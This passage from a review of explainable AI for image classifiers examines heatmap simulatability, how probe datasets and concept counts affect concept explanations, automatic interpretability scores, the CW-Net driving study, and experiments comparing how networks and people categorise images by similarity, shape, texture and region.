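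$$P(c \mid e, x) = \frac{\exp[-\lambda(1 - s_c)]\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} \exp[-\lambda(1 - s_{c'})]\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

The number $\lambda$ controls how strongly similarity counts. The exponential comes from the work of the psychologist Roger Shepard, who found that people's tendency to generalise from one thing to another falls roughly exponentially as the two become less similar.

Suppose someone looks at a photograph of a cardinal and is 80% sure that the network answered "cardinal" and not "summer tanager". The picture has two regions, head and body. The person would mark only the head for a cardinal, $(1, 0)$, and both regions for a tanager, $(0.6, 0.8)$. The actual heatmap highlights only the body, $(0, 1)$, so its similarity is 0 to the cardinal map and 0.8 to the tanager map. With $\lambda = 2$, the heatmap multiplies the odds of "tanager" by $e^{1.6}$, or about 5, and the person's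 belief in "cardinal" drops from 80% to 45%.

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, 59 of which a standard network had misclassified. Participants had to say which of two classes the network had chosen. One group of 41 people saw only the photographs, and another group of 46 also saw heatmaps. Two more groups, of 65 and 72 people, outlined the regions that mattered for each class, and the researchers used the averages of these drawings as the maps people would expect.

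Without heatmaps, people predicted 73% of the time that the network would choose the true class. Heatmaps improved predictions by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and made them about 3 points worse when it was right. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people did worse with the heatmap than without it.

The formula reproduced this pattern, and its predictions for single photographs had a correlation of 0.86 with people's actual performance. Some of that correlation comes from the answers of the group without heatmaps, which the formula starts from and which alone predict a good deal. Including the similarity of the maps also significantly reduced the error on photographs that Yang and colleagues hadn't used to set $\lambda$, which is better evidence for the formula. Two other versions, with a less natural measure of similarity or a different curve in place of the exponential, did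 worse. However, the drawings were more consistent than most people's would be, because the researchers excluded 95 of the 160 people in one drawing group based on how far each person's outlines were from the average.

The theory would explain why no explanation helped participants with the foxes. If people would mark the same parts of the face for a kit fox and a red fox, the heatmap is equally similar to both markings and leaves their belief unchanged, however faithful it is. The theory also predicts problems when a network uses a strategy unfamiliar to people. A heatmap that highlights only snow resembles neither the husky nor the wolf that a person would have outlined. Participants in the husky experiment did learn from such maps, but they saw up to 15 examples, and the formula does not represent learning from one picture to the next.

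### The pictures behind a concept explanation

Concept explanations depend on labelled pictures as well as on the network. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how much the choice of pictures, or "probe dataset", matters. They explained the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, first using ADE20k (19,733 pictures with labelled objects and parts) and then using Pascal (a similar collection of 10,103).

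Their simplest method fits a weighted sum of concept labels to the network's answers. The concepts with the largest weights were very different for the two datasets:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

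The network was the same each time, so these differences come entirely from the pictures used to explain it. Some concepts are much more common in one collection than in the other. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal pictures but 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures.

More sophisticated methods had the same weakness. Network Dissection names single units of a network after the labelled concept that best matches their activity. Of 123 units, 60 got very different names from the ADE20k and Pascal datasets. One unit was named "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal. For TCAV, the researchers used each dataset separately to learn a direction for each of 32 concepts. The two directions for a concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, although each detected the concept well in its own dataset. The choice of probe dataset, like the choice of random pictures, can therefore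 change TCAV's result for a concept.

Ramaswamy and colleagues sensibly recommend probe pictures that resemble the network's training data, but users often have little choice because few large datasets have concept labels.

They also questioned whether networks could be using the concepts in their explanations. If a network recognises a bedroom by first detecting a bed, then beds should be easier to detect than bedrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect concepts from the activations of a standard image network. They scored the classifiers by average precision, which is high if pictures containing the concept rank above those without it, and adjusted the scores for how common each concept is. For scenes, the median score was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the classes. For CUB's birds, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

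The concepts used in actual explanations could also be harder to learn than the classes they explained. One method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by five concepts that all scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). For all ten scene classes that the researchers examined, the explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class.

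Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a correct explanation must use concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That seems too strict, because several poor detectors can be combined into a good one. If five detectors each give the right answer 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. A network could therefore recognise bathrooms better than it recognises any single fixture. Their argument is more convincing when the network can barely detect a concept, as with screen doors, because it is then more likely to be responding to something that accompanies them.

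### How many concepts a person can use

A list of concepts can also be too long to read. One explanation of the answer "bedroom" was a weighted sum of 37 concepts, beginning with +4.2 for a bed, −1.5 for a coffee table and +1.3 for sky. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how 125 people recruited online coped with such lists. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten pictures, these participants ticked the concepts they could see. Software then added up the weights for four possible scenes, and the participants guessed which scene the network had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example pictures per scene and no concepts.

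| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts recognised, of those present | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Network's answer predicted | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Median time per picture | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |

With longer lists, people took more time and overlooked more of the concepts. People who saw only examples predicted almost as well and needed less time.

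Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated the prediction figures for the concept groups from the concepts each participant ticked, not from the participants' own guesses. They took the scene with the highest total as the prediction. They had also chosen only pictures for which the correct ticks lead to the network's answer, so anyone who recognised every concept would have scored 100%. The figures therefore measure how much mistakes in recognising concepts lower the score. They don't show whether anyone came to understand the network well enough to predict its answer without the software.

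In a second task, participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, after seeing how often each version matched the network. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues infer an upper limit of 32 concepts. That limit is a reasonable rule of thumb for novices, but the study didn't find a number of concepts beyond which participants' predictions became much worse. An engineer looking for a fault might well accept a longer list.

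### Language models in place of people

Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of directions, far too many for people to check, so researchers use automatic scores. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the autointerpretability score from research on language models. A captioning model describes each of 16 patches in a picture. A language model receives the captions from five pictures, along with the direction's activity in each patch, and describes what the direction detects. It then uses that description to predict the direction's activity in ten other pictures from their captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Shuffling the captions reduced the score from 0.35 to about zero in one test, so it depends on what the patches contain.

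Chiaburu and colleagues calculated this and six other measures for 27 combinations of autoencoder, image network and dataset. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations well, explaining 89–99% of the variance, but their average interpretability scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. Most of the measures were only weakly or moderately correlated. The interpretability score was not strongly correlated with the monosemanticity score, which measures the similarity of the pictures that activate a direction, although both are meant to show whether a direction has a clear meaning. A developer could therefore make an autoencoder look better or worse by choosing a different measure. But the 27 combinations used only three autoencoder designs, so the correlations partly reflect a few large differences between designs.

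To check the automatic score, the researchers surveyed 21 people and kept the answers of 16. For each of two directions, participants studied pictures in which it was active, wrote down what it seemed to detect, and then predicted its activity in each patch of ten new pictures. Most people recognised the directions as tree branches and water, which matched the language model's descriptions.

| | Language model | People (average) |
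|---|---|---|
| Branches | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Water | 0.88 | 0.63 |

Pictures that were easier for the model also tended to be easier for people, with a correlation of 0.62, but with only 14 usable pictures, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87. The survey covered only two of the autoencoder's more than 12,000 directions, and both concern the background rather than the bird. It makes the automatic score more credible for obvious concepts, but doesn't show that the score works for subtle ones such as the curve of a bill, which a caption might not mention. The survey also tested only whether people could recognize a concept, not whether they could predict a classifier's answer.

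*ConSim* does measure prediction, but only for text classifiers and with language models as participants. Running 24,560 variations with GPT-4o-mini cost about $7. The researchers treated each variation as a vote and counted how often one explanation method beat another. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind ICE and CRAFT, came first overall.

Different language models ranked the methods consistently, and *ConSim* cites earlier work in which such models' results correlated with people's. But language models may agree with one another for reasons that don't apply to people. For example, they can read a long list of concepts without tiring, whereas the participants in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study overlooked more concepts as the list grew. *ConSim* says that language models don't replace studies with people. The models' ranking is best used to choose which methods to test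 on people, and it provides no evidence about pictures.

### Concepts in a car and in a clinic

People in these experiments could take their time studying an explanation, and a wrong prediction did no harm. A person supervising a self-driving car has much less time and much more at stake. CW-Net (concept-wrapper network) uses named concepts to show that person what the car's software is responding to. Researchers at MIT and the self-driving-car company Motional installed it in a real car, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026. CW-Net explains a motion planner, the network that decides how the car should move, rather than a classifier, so its results bear only indirectly on explanations of classifiers.

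*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* claims that the explanations gave the driver a more accurate picture of how the car would behave, which is close to what simulatability measures. The evidence comes from three episodes on the road and an online study of 120 people. The road episodes are more realistic than any laboratory task, but three are too few to show how often the concepts would help or distract a driver in ordinary traffic. Independent tests would also help, because seven of the nine authors named by MIT News work at Motional, including its president.

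The concepts were often wrong. In the preprint, only 23% of those reported as present really were (their precision). How much this matters depends on where the errors arise. If the planner reacted to a parked trailer as if it were a cyclist, the label "cyclist" would be wrong about the road, but it would correctly describe the planner's reaction and help the driver expect the car to slow down. If the error arose only in the added concept layer, and the planner had not reacted as if to a cyclist, the same label would mislead the driver about both the road and the planner.

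Motional's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* presents CW-Net as a step towards more transparent systems, including drones and surgical robots. The researchers are more cautious on their project page. It describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested in a limited range of scenarios with one type of planner, and notes that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities on the display, according to The Rundown AI's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

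Chanda and colleagues (2024) had 116 dermatologists diagnose possible melanomas with help from a classifier that explained its answers using features dermatologists look for. Compared with the classifier's answer alone, the explanations increased the doctors' confidence and their trust in the system but didn't significantly improve their diagnoses. In a 2025 study by the same group, with 76 dermatologists, explanations improved diagnostic accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. Neither study measured how well the doctors could predict the classifier's errors.

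### What people prefer and what helps them

People often say they like concept explanations. Sunnie Kim, who led the *HIVE* study, and colleagues (2023) interviewed users of a bird-identification app, who preferred explanations based on the parts of the bird. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people prefer concepts to heatmaps and examples because concepts resemble human reasoning. The preference is evidence of what users find natural, but an explanation can resemble a birdwatcher's reasoning without describing the network's, as the sentence about the cardinal's black face did.

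People can also strongly prefer explanations that help them little. In the *HIVE* experiments, Kim and colleagues asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it over one with explanations. On average, they wanted it to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. They would accept about 11 extra errors in every 100 high-risk decisions to get explanations, even though the explanations they had just used were poor at revealing errors. People can have other good reasons to want an explanation, such as learning to identify birds or contesting a decision, but those reasons don't make explanations better at revealing a model's errors.

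People's judgments of how well they understand a network are also unreliable. *HIVE* participants rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task, and the rating fell to 3.5 when they learned how they had done. In the experiment with cats and horses, heatmaps slightly improved people's predictions but did not change their confidence.

These experiments leave it unclear whether concepts help people predict a classifier's output better than heatmaps do. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared concepts only with example pictures. Their results can't be compared with those of Colin and colleagues, whose participants chose between two classes instead of four and had no explanation in view when they made their predictions. A fair comparison would give both kinds of explanation to similar people, for the same network, and then remove the explanations before asking them to predict the network's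 output. The fox images would be a good first test, because participants needed to know what the network had detected in them, which heatmaps could not show.

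## Comparisons with how people categorise

Suppose the fox classifier separates the two species by fine differences in fur that no zoologist would use. A faithful explanation has to describe those differences. Concept explanations can therefore be faithful and match human reasoning only as far as the networks themselves categorise as people do. Researchers have compared which things people and networks treat as similar, which features decide their answers, and which categories networks confuse.

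### Judging similarity

In an odd-one-out task, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that differs most from the others. The choice implies that the remaining two are the most similar pair. Researchers can derive the same kind of choice from a network by recording its activations for the three pictures and multiplying them in pairs:

$$s_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$$

The pair with the highest $s$ counts as the most similar, and the third picture is the network's odd one out. The network's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets for which its choice matches people's, and guessing would give 33%.

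If a person and a network make the same choice, that doesn't show they made it for the same reason. If the person considers only whether things are birds, and the network's activation depends only on whether they are red, both could choose the same red bird.

| | Bird | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal | 1 | 1 |
| Summer tanager | 1 | 1 |
| Grey rock | 0 | 0 |
| Blue jay | 1 | 0 |
| Strawberry | 0 | 1 |

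Given a cardinal, a tanager and a rock, the person and the network both choose the rock as the odd one out. Given a cardinal, a blue jay and a strawberry, the person chooses the strawberry, but the network chooses the blue jay.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, looked for the properties behind such choices. They used 4.7 million human judgments about pictures of 1,854 objects, and 20 million choices derived from the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, a standard image classifier. They fitted a short list of non-negative dimensions to predict each set of choices, with most dimensions at zero for any given object. This produced 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

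Two raters classed each dimension as visual (such as "round" or "green"), semantic (such as "food-related"), mixed or unclear, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. People's dimensions were mainly semantic, while the network's were much more often visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same difference, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures.

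Overall, the similarities that people and VGG-16 assigned to pairs of objects had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched dimensions reached 0.80, but even these could differ in meaning. One network dimension seemed to stand for animals, but compared with its human counterpart, it was very low for some pictures of animals and high for cages and mesh. Heatmaps and artificially generated pictures had generally seemed to confirm the names of the network's dimensions, and the mismatches appeared only in the direct comparison with people. The names that people give to discovered concepts may therefore be inaccurate even when such pictures seem to confirm them.

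The study compared similarity judgments, which may draw on knowledge that object recognition doesn't require. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that people might recognise objects mainly by their visual properties. Their results therefore don't show that a birdwatcher uses semantic dimensions to identify a cardinal at a glance.

### Fine distinctions and broad ones

Making a classifier more accurate doesn't reliably bring its measure of how similar images are closer to people's. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) found that larger ImageNet models were more accurate but not consistently better at matching people's odd-one-out choices. Models trained on captioned images, or on larger and more varied collections, matched those choices substantially better.

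Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, found that the mismatch between networks and people depends on how broad the comparison is. They collected new human judgments on three kinds of triplet: those with objects from very different categories, those with objects from a single category, and those that tested the boundary between categories. They then compared several networks with people, before and after training the networks further on human-like judgments.

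| Triplets | Networks before | Networks after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundary | 82–94% (classifiers and image-text models) | up to 93% | 89% |

The worst network on broad categories was an ordinary classifier, which did barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their similar texture, colour or background. Training rewards a classifier for separating lizards from ferns, but not for placing lizards closer to dogs than to ferns.

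For the extra training, Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted the activations of a large vision model so that they reproduced people's odd-one-out choices, including how uncertain people were. They then used this "teacher" model to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters, and used the clusters to create new triplets, typically with two related pictures and one unrelated one. Finally, they trained other networks to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible choice.

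The retrained networks agreed with the majority choice on broad categories more often than people agreed with one another. A majority choice is easier to match than one individual's, so this doesn't mean the networks categorise more like humans than people do. The networks also became uncertain about the same triplets as people. On broad categories, the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from at most 0.18 to about 0.5, although the training data didn't include response times. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the retrained networks were better at classifying new pictures from a single example per class.

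### What similarity leaves out

Two networks can represent the same similarities between images and still use different features to classify them. Suppose both networks compute the same two activations for each image, one for crests and one for thick bills. The first network uses the crest activation as its cardinal logit, and the second uses the bill activation. Their odd-one-out choices are the same for every triplet, because those choices depend only on the activations. But a thick-billed bird with no crest gets a high cardinal score from the second network and a low one from the first.

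Similarities don't even determine what the individual numbers represent. If $R$ is any rotation of the activations, then

$$(Rz_i) \cdot (Rz_j) = z_i \cdot z_j$$

A network that represents crests and bills with separate numbers can make exactly the same choices as one in which each number blends the two. Similarity judgments also do not settle how people combine features, because prototype and exemplar theories both start from similarity.

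Mahner and colleagues found a similar problem. They removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the probability of each choice changed, to find the dimension that mattered most for each triplet. In a sizable fraction of cases, people and the network made the same choice but relied on very different dimensions. Similarly, retraining a network on human-like judgments may place lizards among the animals without making "animal" a step in classifying a lizard. Researchers have to change the image to find out what decides a classification.

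### Texture and shape

The best-known experiment of this kind is by Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used software that transfers the style of one picture to another to create 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks assigned each picture to one of 16 categories. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

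$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

People's shape bias was 96%, while four convolutional networks scored between 17% and 43%, with ResNet-50 at 22%. When the researchers instead trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless as a cue, its score rose to 81%. The network's preference for texture therefore depended at least partly on the training images.

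Later work found serious problems with the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives texture an advantage over shape. People also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the background texture increased the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised pictures did.

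Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise the shape-bias score in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers the network may give. When limited to the test's categories, convolutional networks identified the shape in 20% of the pictures and the texture in 30%, on average. When allowed all their usual labels, they identified 4% and 21%, which lowers the shape bias calculated from these averages from 40% to 16%. People also had trouble with the pictures, and agreed only weakly about which texture each one showed.

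Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead of putting cues in conflict. They cut photographs into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape, or used a 6 × 6 grid to disrupt the parts as well. They smoothed away texture with a filter that mostly preserves edges, and converted photographs to greyscale to remove colour. The table shows the share of their original accuracy that 20 people and three networks retained.

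| | Overall shape disrupted | Parts disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

They conclude that the older networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the form of a part, and had no inherent bias towards texture. But their test measures whether a network can do without a cue, while the conflict test measures which cue it follows when two conflict. A network that can recognise a cat from either its outline or its fur loses little when one is removed, like the earlier small network that needed only a crest or a mask. The network that recognises the cat could still answer "elephant" when the two cues conflict. So the two results are compatible, and both suggest that older networks relied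 heavily on local detail.

Modern training has made networks more like people, and CLIP nearly matches them in this test. But *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reported that standard image networks still mostly followed texture when it conflicted with shape, while networks trained with language guidance shifted towards shape. That experiment used small pictures and a version of the disputed conflict test, so it is better evidence of the shift than of its exact size.

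These findings affect which words an explanation should use. "Crest" and "thick bill" refer to parts with a shape. If a network responds to a feather texture found on cardinals' crests, the word "crest" will suggest that the network would recognise a line drawing of a cardinal, when it might not.

### Regions people find useful

People and networks may also rely on different parts of a picture. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) compared 84 networks with maps of the parts that seemed most useful to people for recognising an object. The maps came from two online games in which a player gradually reveals those parts while a partner tries to name the object. In ClickMe, which supplied maps for 196,499 pictures, the partner is a network; in Clicktionary, which supplied maps for 200, it is another person.

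The researchers used gradient maps for the networks. They measured how similarly the human and gradient maps ranked pixels, then divided the result by the agreement between groups of people, which was 0.66. The best network scored 38% on ClickMe. Networks more accurate than that one tended to match people less well, and the most accurate, at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22%. People usually chose animals' faces and the useful parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while networks relied more on the surroundings.

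Noise in gradient maps may cause part of this mismatch. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) continues this research with smoothed gradients and also reports a growing gap between people and the most accurate networks. The closest match came from a network trained to resist images designed to fool it. Such training tends to produce cleaner gradients, which may partly explain the closer match.

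Fel and colleagues ran a second experiment that did not use gradient maps. They hid most of each picture behind noise, revealed between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had found most important, and gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether the picture showed an animal. They compared how quickly accuracy rose for people and for networks as more pixels became visible. Again, more accurate networks tended to resemble people less. This is stronger evidence of a real difference, although pictures surrounded by noise are unlike the photographs the networks were trained on.

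The researchers also trained networks to use the regions people chose. Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, the training minimised

$$L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert P_i(g)^{+} - P_i(\phi)^{+} \big\rVert$$

Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification error, $g$ is the network's gradient map and $\phi$ is the map from ClickMe. $P_i$ standardises a map at the $i$th level of coarseness, and the plus sign keeps only the map's positive values. One vision transformer's match with people rose from 29% to 73%, and its ImageNet accuracy rose by about four percentage points.

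After retraining, the transformer also behaved much more like people in the experiment with hidden pixels, which was not part of its training. This suggests that retraining changed how it used the pictures, and did not just teach it to produce human-looking gradients.

### Whether mistakes respect human categories

Concepts also have relationships. A cardinal is a songbird and a songbird is an animal, so confusing a cardinal with a tanager seems more reasonable than confusing it with a fire engine. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, measure whether a network's uncertainty follows a hierarchy of this kind. They add up the probabilities of related classes at each level, then calculate how much the entropy $H$, or uncertainty, falls between one level and the next:

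$$\text{abstraction match} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[H(\text{specific level}) - H(\text{general level})\big]$$

The sum runs over $N$ pictures. Suppose a network gives three classes probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, so the entropy is 1.37 bits. If the classes are a cardinal, a tanager and a grosbeak, all the probability goes to "songbird" at the next level up and the entropy drops to zero. If they are a cardinal, a strawberry and a fire engine, the entropy stays at 1.37 bits. The two cases would look equally uncertain from the three probabilities alone.

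Boggust and colleagues applied this to a small network that sorts tiny photographs into 100 classes, grouped under 20 broader headings. The network was confident of one class, or at least of one heading, in nearly half of its decisions but in only 18% of its mistakes. In half of its mistakes, it divided the probability among at least four headings. It did much better with some groups than others. For example, merging babies, boys, girls, men and women into "people" removed 74% of its uncertainty about them.

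Some of the apparent errors reflect the hierarchy more than the network. The network confused sharks with whales and dolphins, which the hierarchy separates because sharks are fish, but most people would probably struggle to tell them apart in a photograph 32 pixels wide. The dataset also splits vehicles into two arbitrary groups because every heading must have exactly five classes. A hierarchy records how people organise knowledge, not which pictures they confuse, so a fairer test would give people the same tiny photographs. The method uses only the network's outputs, so it cannot distinguish between networks that make the same confusions for different reasons.

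### Human words or the network's own terms

Describing a network's computation in human words can hide the parts that don't match human concepts. For example, calling VGG-16's strange dimension "animal" makes it easy to understand but hides the cages and mesh that are also part of it. Listing the 4,096 weights that predict the dimension from the layer's activation would hide nothing, but nobody could understand the list.

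Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines form different concepts. They warn that using familiar names for machine concepts encourages confirmation bias. For example, researchers called a unit in a language model that tracked whether reviews were favourable a "sentiment neuron", which suggests that it works like human sentiment. A new word would remind researchers that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways they haven't yet discovered.

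The choice of words can also limit what researchers find. In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a tool that retrieves an autoencoder's directions by comparing their written descriptions with a list of human concepts. Directions for food and for electronic devices formed clearer groups in the deeper layers of a language model. The tool is an efficient way to look for known categories, but like TCAV, it can't reveal concepts missing from the list.

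Some people expect the conflict to disappear as models improve, but Hewitt and colleagues argue that systems with superhuman abilities will probably widen the gap. Evidence from image networks doesn't fully support either view. Larger ImageNet classifiers haven't consistently moved closer to people, but learning from captions has helped. The growing mismatch in image regions could also be due to shortcuts rather than superhuman vision, since Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the most accurate networks may be exploiting shortcuts in ImageNet.

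One response to the dilemma is to train networks to use human concepts. The retraining experiments show that this can work without reducing accuracy. But like built-in explanations, it doesn't help with networks already in use, and it guarantees a match only on what the researchers measured. Human habits with everyday objects may also be the wrong target for other tasks. Burgert and colleagues found that medical classifiers often depended more on colour, and classifiers of aerial and satellite images more on texture. Training those networks to rely more on shape could remove information they need.

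Another reply is to teach people the machine's concepts. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut et al., 2023) extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. Four top grandmasters became better at solving positions that illustrated these concepts after studying examples. This is good evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts, but the sample was very small, and grandmasters are unusually well prepared to learn new chess ideas.

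Hewitt and colleagues tried the idea by adding new words to a language model's vocabulary. Two of the words controlled the length and variety of its answers. But those experiments taught human concepts to the machine, and it is easier to check whether a machine has learned a human concept than whether a person has understood a machine's concept. A direct test for VGG-16's animal-like dimension would be to show people many examples, including the cages, and ask them to predict the dimension's value for new pictures.

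The remaining reply is to accept partial explanations and say how much they leave out, which may be less than one would expect. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, dimensions that raters couldn't interpret accounted for only 8% of the variance in VGG-16's dimensions. The figure for people's own dimensions was 4%, so even human similarity judgments aren't fully explained by properties people can name.

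Several concept methods already report how much of a logit their concepts leave unexplained. The cages and mesh in the animal-like dimension would not show up in this remainder, because the dimension had a name and would count as explained. Users also need to know how well each name fits, which requires testing the concept on pictures chosen to distinguish it from the human concept, such as an animal outside a cage and a cage without an animal.
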